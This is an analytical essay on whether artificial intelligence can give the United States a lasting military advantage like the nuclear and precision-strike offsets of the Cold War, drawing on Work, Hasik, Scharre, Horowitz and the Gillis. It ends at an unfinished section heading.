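# Whether AI can give the United States a lasting military advantage of the kind earlier offset strategies sought

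## Offset strategy and the argument that AI cannot supply one

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for a rival's military advantage, usually in numbers, with better technology or methods of fighting. A country that follows one spends on research and a new class of weapon instead of on more soldiers, tanks and aircraft. The term is used mainly in American defence planning, for two Cold War policies and a third, announced in November 2014, that relied largely on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines. People have disputed since the week of that announcement whether AI can give the United States the kind of advantage that nuclear weapons and guided missiles once did.

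Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who ran the 2014 programme, said in Brussels in April 2016 that to offset means never trying to match an opponent "tank for tank, plane for plane, person for person" (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). Matching costs too much, and he thought it wrong for democracies to keep standing forces large enough to do it. James Hasik, a professor at the US National Defense University, adds in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that a well-made offset may impose such costs on adversaries that they decide not to become actual enemies.

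### The three offsets

In the early 1950s NATO faced 175 Soviet divisions, and President Eisenhower estimated that it would need 92 American and allied divisions to have any chance of checking them. In a January 2015 speech, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, Work recalled that neither the budget nor the politics of the time allowed for a force that large. Eisenhower's policy, the New Look, cut military manpower and relied on the threat of nuclear weapons.

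By the 1970s the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to make that threat hard to believe. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, turned to precision strike, which uses a command network to link sensors that find distant targets with guided weapons that hit them. Their Assault Breaker project, which paired airborne sensors with missiles that scattered anti-tank munitions, was demonstrated successfully in New Mexico in 1982. By 1984 the chief of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could match the destructive effect of tactical nuclear weapons.

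Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset on 15 November 2014 to restore the American military lead. China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences that made it much harder for American forces to fight in Asia or Europe. According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, RAND, 2021), the strategy's main aim was therefore no longer to offset a rival's greater numbers, as it had been in the Cold War.

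Hagel's speech named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing such as 3-D printing. These technologies are more closely related than the list suggests. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) explained that a weapon without a human crew needs no armour or life support, so it can be small and cheap enough to send out in expendable swarms. Software, meanwhile, can do the first sorting of the drone video that rooms full of young analysts were watching. Robert Work soon narrowed the list. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported a talk in which he said the Third Offset "basically hypothesizes" that progress in AI and autonomy will lead to a new era of humans and machines working and fighting together.

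He had set out five building blocks for this in November 2015, in the conversation that the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript preserves:

- learning machines, to react to cyberattacks, jamming or incoming missiles faster than a person can;
- human-machine collaboration, in which software helps a person decide (his example was the F-35 fighter, which fuses sensor data and displays it inside the pilot's helmet);
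- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and combat apps for soldiers;
- human-machine combat teaming, with crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting side by side;
- autonomous weapons.

All five were to share one network. Some hardware and software followed. Hasik describes the Perdix demonstration, in which about a hundred tiny networked aircraft cooperated on reconnaissance. Hasik also describes the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed prototype boat for trailing submarines, and a team that Work set up to build software for sifting surveillance video.

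### Doubts from the first week

A few terms help explain the doubts. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of a way of using it, from its first owner to others. First-mover advantage is what a country gains by having a capability before its rivals do. A fast follower lets others innovate and matches them soon after. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone, including foreign armies, can download and run.

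At the launch, Hagel conceded that the Pentagon "no longer has exclusive access" to the most advanced technology and could no longer control its development as it once had, in a speech quoted in AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). Four days later, at a conference in Washington, Work said that the first two offsets had been hard to duplicate, but that the new competitors stole designs and could "duplicate things very fast", according to Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Will Copy ‘Offset Strategy’ Quickly*. The last offset had lasted four decades, he said, and the next one was unlikely to last as long. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told the same audience that the agency used to invest confident of a lead of 10, 20, maybe 30 years over anyone else, but could no longer do so. She did not much regret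 the change, because the same spread of technology had raised living standards everywhere. Such dominance by one nation was also historically unusual. Until the First World War, civilian inventions such as the telegraph, the railway and the internal combustion engine had driven military technology, and every power could buy them.

Work built these doubts into the plan, promising a lead that the United States would have to keep renewing. In January 2015 he said that the Cold War planners had known their one adversary and could pick a field in which the United States would hold an enduring advantage, whereas he faced several adversaries and a set of technologies that commercial firms were driving. He proposed to update the strategy continually, with some technologies for the next five years, others to field in the 2020s, and research that might produce results in the 2030s. At the Reagan forum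 that November he said the result would not be "an enduring 40-year advantage". Fast followers did not worry him as long as the United States stayed ahead of them.

Hasik doubted that the United States would have a lead to renew. A real offset strategy, in his account, means concentrating on areas where the United States excels and the Chinese do not *and could not*. AI did not meet that standard, or at least nobody had shown that it did. Chinese and Russian firms belonged to the world economy and had the same commercial technology as American ones, and carmakers and internet companies stood to gain far more from innovating than any defence contractor did. He also questioned which side would benefit. American expeditions depend on ports, cargo ships, large airbases and aircraft carriers, all of which are concentrated targets. If autonomous precision weapons become generally available, they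 may hurt the United States more, because its forces have to cross the Pacific.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, reviewed the three offsets in the July/August 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs* and concluded that "this time, such a strategy will not work". Scharre (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that cheap drones need no special technology and the United States is bad at making them. Ukraine produces four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The second is that Chinese AI models trail the leading American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. He expects that within months China's military will have models as capable as those that helped American planners choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

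Scharre overstates the case when he writes that the Third Offset persuaded American officials they could cement an enduring advantage. Work, at least, repeatedly denied in public that they could. But the ambition persists. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose leaders earlier ran the congressionally mandated commission on AI and national security, devotes a part to "Achieving Offset", with a chapter on dominating evolving technology.

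### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case from Work to Scharre comes to this:

1. An offset pays only while rivals cannot match it.
2. Nuclear weapons and precision strike stayed out of rivals' reach long enough to pay.
3. Companies make AI for civilian markets, and it reaches rivals quickly.
4. So AI cannot give the United States a lasting military advantage.

Premise 1 leaves out what matching an advantage costs the rival. Andrew Marshall, one of the strategists behind the second offset, argued in 1972 for ways to "induce Soviet costs to rise". Gentile and colleagues explain that pressure to keep up with American modernisation might strain the Soviet economy and force uncomfortable choices on the Kremlin. On this reasoning, a rival's spending to catch up is part of the return on the investment. But this works only if copying is expensive, and distillation lets a follower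 train a comparable model at a fraction of the leader's cost. An innovation can even wipe out the innovator's own head start. Hasik's example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made all other battleships obsolescent, including Britain's own, and so almost gave the German navy hope of catching up.

Another objection is that even a short lead has value. Work's rolling programme was based on that assumption, and Scharre himself wants to stretch a three-month lead to eighteen months. The value of a lead depends on how quickly a military can put a new tool to use, and the second offset is a discouraging precedent. Work dated it from 1975, but in the Gulf War fifteen years later, only a small portion of the American force was really equipped to fire guided munitions. The planners of the 1970s had time for this delay because the Soviet Union was not about to catch up. If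 a military needs years to absorb a model that its rivals will have in months, it gains little from being first, unless a lead in AI can somehow be used to build a larger one.

The second premise is a claim about history, and it is less certain than the speeches suggested. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a "First Offset"; advocates of the third attached the label much later. More seriously, Gentile and colleagues point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can establish whether the American technological advantage would have stopped it. The Gulf War did show what precision strike could do, but against Iraq, a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union. The remaining evidence is that the weapons worried Soviet planners. That counts for something, since deterrence was the purpose, but it doesn't establish that the weapons would have stopped an invasion.

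The nuclear offset also did not depend on the Soviet Union lacking a bomb. According to Hasik, the planners of the New Look recognised from the start that the Soviets would eventually have many nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014) dates the end of that offset to when Moscow gained a credible second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack) and then parity. If an offset can keep working for a while after the rival has the basic technology, the quick spread of AI is weaker evidence against an AI offset than it seems. The advantage would last until the rival built a force that cancelled it, which can take much longer than obtaining the first example of the technology.

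Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, that companies lead in AI, is hardly disputed, and Hagel, Work, Hasik and Scharre all make it. The second, that the technology therefore reaches rivals quickly, is true of models but much less obviously true of everything else a military needs in order to use them. An army that downloads an open-weight model does not get the sensors, classified data or weapons to go with it, and it needs chips to run the model at scale. Scharre wants tighter export controls because computing power would still limit how much AI China could use "even if China has access to AI models with the same capabilities". He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have held back some of their most capable models for fear of cyberattacks, which slows copying, though he does not expect copying to stop.

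Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if military advantage comes from possessing a technology and not from how a force uses it. Yet none of the main doubters believes this. In his 2015 speech, Work compared the present to the years between the world wars, when radar, aircraft, submarines, radios and motor vehicles were all advancing at once and the advantage went to "the people who could pick and choose and put them together". Hasik warns that machine learning "will be no substitute for organizational learning". Scharre gives the example of Britain, which was the first to innovate with aircraft carriers and had some of the best aircraft technology in the world. But it gave responsibility for naval aviation to the air force, and by the approach of the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States. Scharre also cites the political scientist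 Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years.

If the advantage depends on how AI is used, two countries with the same models could remain unequal for a long time, and AI could contribute to a lasting American advantage even if other countries had it too. Work took this view at the Reagan forum, where he said that the enduring American advantage was in people, and that an authoritarian rival could copy the new way of fighting only by changing its military and, eventually, its society. He offered no evidence for this large claim. By the same reasoning, a rival that used AI better could hold the lasting advantage, and the United States may not be the better user. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, using technology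 already within its reach, but according to Scharre it got only hundreds.

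## How exclusive nuclear weapons and precision strike were

Robert Work told allies in 2015 that both Cold War offsets had lasted for decades. The dates when rivals acquired each technology help show whether the offsets lasted because rivals lacked it or for some other reason.

| | Nuclear weapons | Precision strike |
|---|---|---|
| First American possession | July 1945 | Laser-guided bombs in quantity by 1972; a working network in tests in 1982 |
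| First American reliance on it as an offset | October 1953 | 1977 |
| First rival possession | August 1949 | Soviet guided missiles in combat by 1973; Chinese networks by the mid-2010s |
| Rough parity | Early 1970s | Mid-2010s by American estimates, and only close to the rivals' own territory |

In both cases the Soviet Union had some version of the weapon before the United States made an offset of it.

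### A short nuclear monopoly and a longer superiority

A country has a monopoly on a weapon when nobody else has it, and superiority when a rival has fewer or has poorer means of delivering them. The American nuclear monopoly ran from the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, but its military value was limited. By 1949 the United States had 200 nuclear weapons, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005). That May, a committee reporting to the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

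Eisenhower adopted the New Look four years after the American nuclear monopoly ended, approving its founding document, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953. NSC 162/2 stated that the Soviet Union already had enough bombs and aircraft to do serious damage to the United States, if the crews flew one-way missions, and that it might soon be able to cripple American industry (National Security Council, 1953). The Council still wanted a force built around massive retaliation, because the United States had more bombs and much better ways to deliver them. American bombers could use bases on allied territory, which the Council expected to need for years. The Soviet Union could not gain similar bases within reach of the United States just by testing a bomb.

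The Council also foresaw how the advantage would end. Once both countries had what it called "atomic plenty", each could devastate the other and neither could prevent retaliation, so both would hesitate to start a general war. The threat of such a war would then do less to deter smaller attacks. By late 1954 a draft of the successor policy, the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, counted the Soviet approach to nuclear plenty as part of the greatest peril the country had ever faced. A related planning paper in the State Department's published records set out what to do before "mutual atomic plenty" arrived, chiefly getting the Western coalition into a condition to negotiate.

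The American nuclear advantage lasted fairly long, partly because the United States kept building warheads. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to a Pentagon fact sheet quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, a compilation begun by Tsui (2000). The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, but it still had to build an arsenal. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013), by a defence analyst who once ran the Pentagon's office of program analysis, dates Soviet parity in intercontinental nuclear arms to the early 1970s.

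The United States stopped relying on nuclear weapons as a substitute for soldiers earlier than that. Hasik recounts that in 1956 the US Army reorganised its infantry divisions into five dispersed battle groups each, to survive on an atomic battlefield. After President Kennedy introduced Flexible Response in early 1961, the Army decided that future battlefields would probably not be nuclear, and by 1965 it had returned to conventional formations. So the nuclear offset lasted about eight years if measured by American confidence in fighting with the weapons, and nearly twenty if measured to parity. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016) calls this advantage short-lived, though even eight years is twice the length of the monopoly.

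### Precision strike and its parts

Guided weapons were never exclusively American. In September 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-controlled glide bombs (Watts 2006, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*). In the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Egypt and Syria used Soviet guided missiles to destroy large numbers of Israeli tanks and aircraft, and Hasik lists those losses among the events that turned American planners towards precision weapons. The United States had already used guided weapons heavily by then. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and about half were direct hits.

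The Pentagon then set out to build a larger system that could find moving targets far behind the front and hit them within minutes. Watts argues that long-range precision strike properly means this kind of system, and that the distance a weapon flies is a poor guide to whether a strike qualifies. By his definition, a stealth aircraft that bombed a telephone exchange in Baghdad in 1991 made a short-range strike, because intelligence officers had located the building beforehand and the pilot found it with the aircraft's own sensor. A drone strike on a Taliban commander in Pakistan is long-range even though the bomb falls only a short way, because the operators are in Nevada and depend on satellites to see the target and give the order.

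The research began in 1973. Tomes (2014), in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, gives much of the credit to Malcolm Currie, who became the Pentagon's research chief that year and directed DARPA to work on the Soviet conventional threat. Currie told Congress that he planned to spend about 40 percent of fiscal year 1977 research and development funds, more than four billion dollars, on battlefield problems. The money went into precision strike, surveillance, night fighting, stealth aircraft and the satellite navigation system that became GPS. In 1975 a Pentagon planning study concluded that conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in many circumstances.

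William Perry, who inherited this work in 1977, had the agency combine the pieces in Assault Breaker, in which a ground station turned the radar data into targets for the missiles. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), which Work co-wrote after leaving the Pentagon, says the system's 1982 tests showed on a small scale what an operational network like it could do.

The Soviet General Staff took the tests very seriously, although the United States had little to put in the field. Tomes notes that many of the systems reached American units only in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The offset therefore influenced the Soviet Union several years before the United States had most of the systems. NATO did not formally endorse the plan to strike Soviet reinforcements deep behind the front until 1986.

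The Gulf War of 1991 was the first real trial of precision strike, and the results were mixed. F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of the sorties but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets. One ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Yet only 8 percent of the weapons that American forces used were guided. The forces also had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when nearby aircrews saw one fire. Watts concludes that the Americans had most of the components but had not yet combined them into a system that could hit targets that appeared only briefly. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, more than 60 percent of the munitions in the air campaign were guided. American special forces eventually learned to strike individual al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders in real time, about three decades after the research began.

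The United States took a long time to combine guided weapons with sensors and command systems, and a rival could expect difficulty too. The National Interest's *What America's Big New Defense Plan Gets Wrong* argues that an adversary can copy a laser-guided bomb, but that making such bombs in large quantities and linking them to advanced sensors and command systems is "another thing entirely". Guided weapons spread more widely than the ability to strike precisely at long range. By 2013 at least ten countries, including Iran, were making short-range guided weapons, and the US Army was developing a guidance kit that would screw into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell for less than $3,000. Yet that same year Watts still described long-range precision strike as a virtual American monopoly. In the mid-1990s, many American analysts had assumed that the new way of fighting would spread quickly.

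Difficulty is only part of his explanation. France and Britain had long been technically able to build such networks but did not want to pay for them. Russia was also able to build them but lacked the money. No other country had commitments around the world that required it to find and hit mobile targets an ocean away. *The Strategist* adds that the United States had little competition because the Soviet economy was failing in the 1980s and China's long boom was only beginning. The four decades that Work claims for this offset therefore overstate how hard it was to copy, since for much of that time no country with enough money was trying.

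China did try to match American precision strike. In 1993, with the Gulf War in mind, President Jiang Zemin told the Chinese military to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Three years later, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier groups, which the Chinese could not track. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called it a mistake, but China did not believe that American targeting networks could make one. CNAS describes the programme that followed as an offset strategy in reverse, in which China would first compete from technological inferiority, then reach rough parity, and finally take the lead. Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, and industrial espionage saved some development costs.

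China also had an easier task than the United States. Airbases and ports don't move, so an accurate ballistic missile can hit them without a sophisticated network. But a missile fired at a moving aircraft carrier from 1,000 kilometres away needs updated information about its target during the flight, so China's development of such a missile, a version of the DF-21, is better evidence that it was acquiring the whole system. Late in the Obama administration, Work said that Russia and China had invested enough to reach "rough guided munitions parity". In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea 2025), Bajraktari, who served under Work in those years, said that competitors had caught up in guided weapons, sensors and regional networks, but only locally.

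A determined rival with a fast-growing budget probably needed about twenty years, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, to match American precision strike near its own coast. It had not matched the American ability to carry out such strikes on the other side of the world.

### Work's three differences

The three differences Work listed in January 2015 were how long an advantage would last, how many adversaries there were, and where the technology came from. All three are real, but the history shows that each is smaller than he suggested.

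According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Different This Time*, he contrasted the enduring advantages of the Cold War with a present in which opponents match American capabilities much faster. The contrast is fair for the 1970s but not for 1953, when the National Security Council wrote in the document that launched the policy that it expected its advantage to run out.

He thought that adversaries as different as North Korea, China and armed groups would probably each need a different approach, so he preferred to speak of offset strategies in the plural. The Soviet Union dominated Cold War planning, but Eisenhower also tried to use nuclear threats against China over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and critics of the New Look still cite the results.

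His third difference has most influenced later arguments about AI. He said that military laboratories had generally produced the earlier advances, whereas companies were now driving the new ones. In a critique of offset strategies, the Stimson Center develops this point using the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's distinction between closed and open innovation. In closed innovation, governments pay for secret programmes and control who sees the results, while in open innovation, companies sell cheap, adaptable products to anyone.

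The argument that commercial origins make a technology spread fits nuclear weapons well, but precision strike less well. Guided weapons, airborne radars and the computers that connected them all depended on microelectronics, which had large civilian markets in the 1970s. Tomes writes that Perry saw rapid progress in microchips and computer processing as a chance to multiply the power of existing weapons. Work mentioned that people from industry had led the panels of the 1970s planning study, which the Pentagon could no longer allow because it might give their companies an unfair advantage. If commercial origins were enough to make a technology spread, the Soviet Union should have had precision strike too.

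One reason the Soviet Union did not match American precision strike is that its industry could not make the electronics. Watts cites a 1985 CIA assessment, subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", which judged that the Soviet Union was as much as a decade behind in the digital computing that precision strike required. Soviet agencies bought and stole Western chips and computers, and Soviet engineers copied some of them, including IBM's System/360 family of mainframes. But the engineers could not learn from a chip how to manufacture it by the million with few defects, and while they worked that out, Western companies were moving on to the next generation. The civilian sales that spread microelectronics through the West also helped those companies pay for this work. Soviet factories had no comparable consumer market, so they fell further behind.

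Export controls made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated them through a committee known as CoCom, whose members agreed not to sell listed strategic goods freely to the Soviet bloc. The lists came to include advanced computers and chip-making equipment. Some restricted goods still got through, and some breaches were serious. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. It is hard to know how much the controls contributed, because the Soviet Union never had free access to Western equipment and there is no direct evidence of what its industry could have done with it. The controls probably mattered most in chip-making, where Soviet industry was weakest, because a country that cannot build the machines has to import them.

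The Soviet Union could not easily close the gap by spending more either. By CNAS's figures, its economy even at its height was only about 40 percent the size of the American one, and the US National Security Council estimated in 1953 that it was already devoting a sixth of its output to the military. In Watts's account, Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the competition with the United States to restructure a failing economy.

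Precision strike relied partly on commercial technology, but it stayed out of the Soviet Union's reach for a long time because the Soviet Union was outside the market that produced the chips. China trades in that market and manufactures for it, which is a larger change since the 1970s than the shift from military to commercial laboratories. With its controls on advanced chips, the United States is trying to partly exclude China from that market again.

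### Doubts about the success story

Critics have also asked what these long leads achieved. In *Superiority at any Price?*, Van Jackson (2014), a former Pentagon strategist, grants that the New Look achieved its basic military aim but argues that, in its political context, it failed in crucial respects. His main evidence comes from the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958. The threat of massive retaliation did not deter China from starting them, and China ended up with the Dachen islands, which Taiwan had claimed. A threat to destroy a country over a few small islands was hard to believe. Jackson also blames American nuclear threats for encouraging China, and eventually North Korea, to build nuclear weapons.

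These are serious drawbacks, though the crises are better evidence of the limits of the nuclear advantage than of whether it existed. Eisenhower's officials had predicted that growing Soviet atomic strength would weaken the deterrent against peripheral attacks. Jackson has a stronger case when he objects to basing long-term defence plans on what officials knew to be a "wasting asset". The defence of the policy is that the asset saved money while it lasted, and Work credits it with allowing Eisenhower to spend less than had earlier been projected.

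Analysts disagree about whether precision weapons or better troops won the Gulf War. The Stimson Center calls the Iraqi defeat "overdetermined", because American troops were so much better trained and led that the result doesn't show how much the technology mattered. An article in Small Wars Journal indirectly supports this by treating guided weapons as one part of the American military's wider recovery after Vietnam, which also included an all-volunteer force, new tanks and other equipment, and realistic training against live opponents. The small share of munitions that were guided in 1991 also supports this view. But the F-117's results are difficult to explain by training alone, and the Chinese leadership, which had good reason to study the war carefully, concluded that high-technology weapons would dominate the next one.

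Brown, at least, was deliberately pursuing an offset strategy. Hasik found that he called his policy the "Offset Strategy" himself, and that his annual report to Congress for fiscal year 1982 used the word "offset" fifteen times. This is evidence against the view of some writers that there was no deliberate strategy. The Navalist, for example, compares Eisenhower, Brown and Perry to Renaissance artists, who didn't know they were living in a renaissance.

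The American leads in nuclear weapons and precision strike both outlasted any monopoly on the basic weapon. The United States stayed ahead in nuclear arms for more than twenty years after the first Soviet test, and in precision strike for about forty years after Soviet guided missiles had proved effective in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights. The leads lasted because rivals needed more than a bomb or a guided missile to catch up. The Soviet Union also needed long-range bombers and missiles in large numbers, and China needed satellites, radars and a command system that could pass a target's position to a missile in time.

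## What makes a military technology easy or hard to copy

What a rival lacks in order to catch up differs from one technology to another. A technology is excludable to the extent that its owner can keep it from rivals, and five things can make it so:

- secrecy, which holds until someone steals or leaks the design, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb;
- cost, which keeps out poor countries but not rich ones;
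- complexity, where a rival has the design and the money but not the experience to make the thing work;
- control of inputs, such as the chip-making machines that the West withheld from the Soviet bloc;
- organisational change, where a rival can get the equipment but would have to retrain its people, promote different officers or give up an established way of fighting to benefit from it.

Unlike the other factors, organisational change is outside the control of the technology's owner. It can hurt the leader more than the follower, because the force that is best at the old way of fighting has the most to give up.

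### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a country adopts a military innovation only if it can afford to buy or build it and can make the changes in recruiting, training and operations that the innovation requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz, who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, adapted the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

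Under Horowitz's theory, the cheaper, more commercial and less disruptive a military innovation is, the faster it should spread and the less its first owner should gain. Only rich countries can afford large aircraft carriers, whereas finished software costs little to copy. A profitable commercial product attracts imitators in other countries. An innovation is more disruptive if it changes what a military regards as its main task or threatens the people with the highest status, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

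How widely a military technology spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the 2010 book, nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. As the cost fell, more countries could acquire them. Carrier warfare was expensive and hard to organise, and most navies preferred to counter it with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Suicide bombing required little money but a large change in how a terrorist group operated. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

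A commercial market helps a military technology spread, as railways and stealth aircraft show. A nineteenth-century army could use railways to mass troops far faster than before, but companies built the lines mainly to make money shipping goods. Dense networks spread around the world, and no country could keep an advantage in railways themselves. By mid-century all the European powers had railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Stealth, by contrast, has only military uses, costs a lot per aircraft and is very complex, so few countries can copy it.

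The evidence for the theory is weaker than these cases suggest. Horowitz tested it statistically on 233 terrorist groups, expecting older organisations to be less flexible and so less likely to take up suicide bombing. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli disputed the result, and defended their criticism in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing"* (2015). Horowitz had measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, so a group formed in 1983 counted as 23 years old even if it had lasted only one year. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they may simply have been following that example.

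The Gillis also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to adopt it, when some may not have wanted to. They added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. With that measure included, the effect Horowitz had found was not statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor guide to motive. That seems right, but it doesn't justify his own use of age as a measure.

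The Gillis accept that organisation generally matters to military innovation. Their distinction between being unable and being unwilling also applies to states. France and Britain were reluctant to pay for long-range precision strike, and anyone who took this as a sign that they couldn't develop it would have overestimated how hard the technology was to copy.

### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

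A theory about weapons is hard to apply to AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, which Horowitz compares to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Training an advanced algorithm also takes a great deal of computing hardware, while running it takes much less. Horowitz gives the example of an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. The autonomous version would differ only in its software. If computing power becomes cheap, many countries could train such software themselves. If it stays expensive, most would have to get the software through trade, agreements with allies or theft.

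In Horowitz's first scenario, the most useful military AI rests on commercial AI. Companies around the world have strong reasons to develop it, and firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow closely. Researchers publish their methods, and some companies give away their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow machine-learning software in 2015. Leads would therefore be short. If the leading militaries all had systems of about the same quality, they would probably compete on the number of systems and the quality of their plans and training. Horowitz thinks this would resemble the late nineteenth-century competition over steel, chemicals and electricity more than the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes.

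In the second scenario, the most important applications need research that only militaries do. Horowitz's main example is battle management software, which coordinates an entire operation at machine speed and for which he saw no obvious civilian equivalent. Even software with a civilian equivalent, such as image recognition, may need protection against hacking, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) that civilian versions do not. Some components would also depend on classified information. First movers could then keep their advantage for longer, and competition would narrow to leading militaries such as those of the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz did not think this would necessarily favour the United States, because China's military might shift the balance of power in Asia if it developed battle-management algorithms sooner or was more willing to use them.

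Horowitz did not say which scenario he thought more likely, and each could hold for different parts of the same system. He was writing about narrow AI, programs that each do one task, which he expected to matter most to militaries over the following two decades. A narrow program for running a battle would have no commercial equivalent. But a general language model can sort reports and compare plans without anyone inventing a separate military version, and American planners used such models in the war with Iran. Commercial models can therefore do some of the work that Horowitz placed in the military-only scenario, though protection against an enemy's interference still belongs there.

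### The case that copying has become harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the "advantage of backwardness" has shrunk because weapons have become so much more complex over the past 150 years. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron used the term for the money and time a latecomer saves by learning from the pioneer's research and avoiding the pioneer's mistakes. The paper challenges many scholars' assumption that globalisation and computer hacking have increased this advantage.

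A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

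An imitator therefore needs far more of what the Gillis call absorptive capacity: the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects that allow a country to use foreign knowledge. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. The Gillis argue that advanced weapons now have such specific requirements that a strong civilian industry gives little help. For example, the John Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make quiet submarine propellers like the American ones, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The machine tools that Toshiba's subsidiary sold illegally to the Soviet Union provided the necessary accuracy.

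The other consequence is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fraction of the knowledge. Even the original maker can lose it. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, few records of the process remained and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

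To test the argument, the Gillis compare two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, when Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. The German navy had ignored intelligence about the new design, and its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines because he feared costlier ships would break his political coalition. Yet Germany matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years. German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners by 1910–11, and Krupp's six-inch armour was about as good as eight-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot almost equally well, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting.

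China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much more help. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It hired engineers who had worked for Western aerospace firms, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble an earlier fighter, the Su-27. Still, the J-20 took roughly as long as the F-22 to go from the start of development to service. It entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with older engines that could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

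The Gillis' evidence on money is much weaker than their evidence on time. They cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those figures imply 16 to 30 percent. More importantly, unit price mostly reflects the cost of building an aircraft, whereas an imitator hopes to save on research.

### Battleships, missiles and stealth

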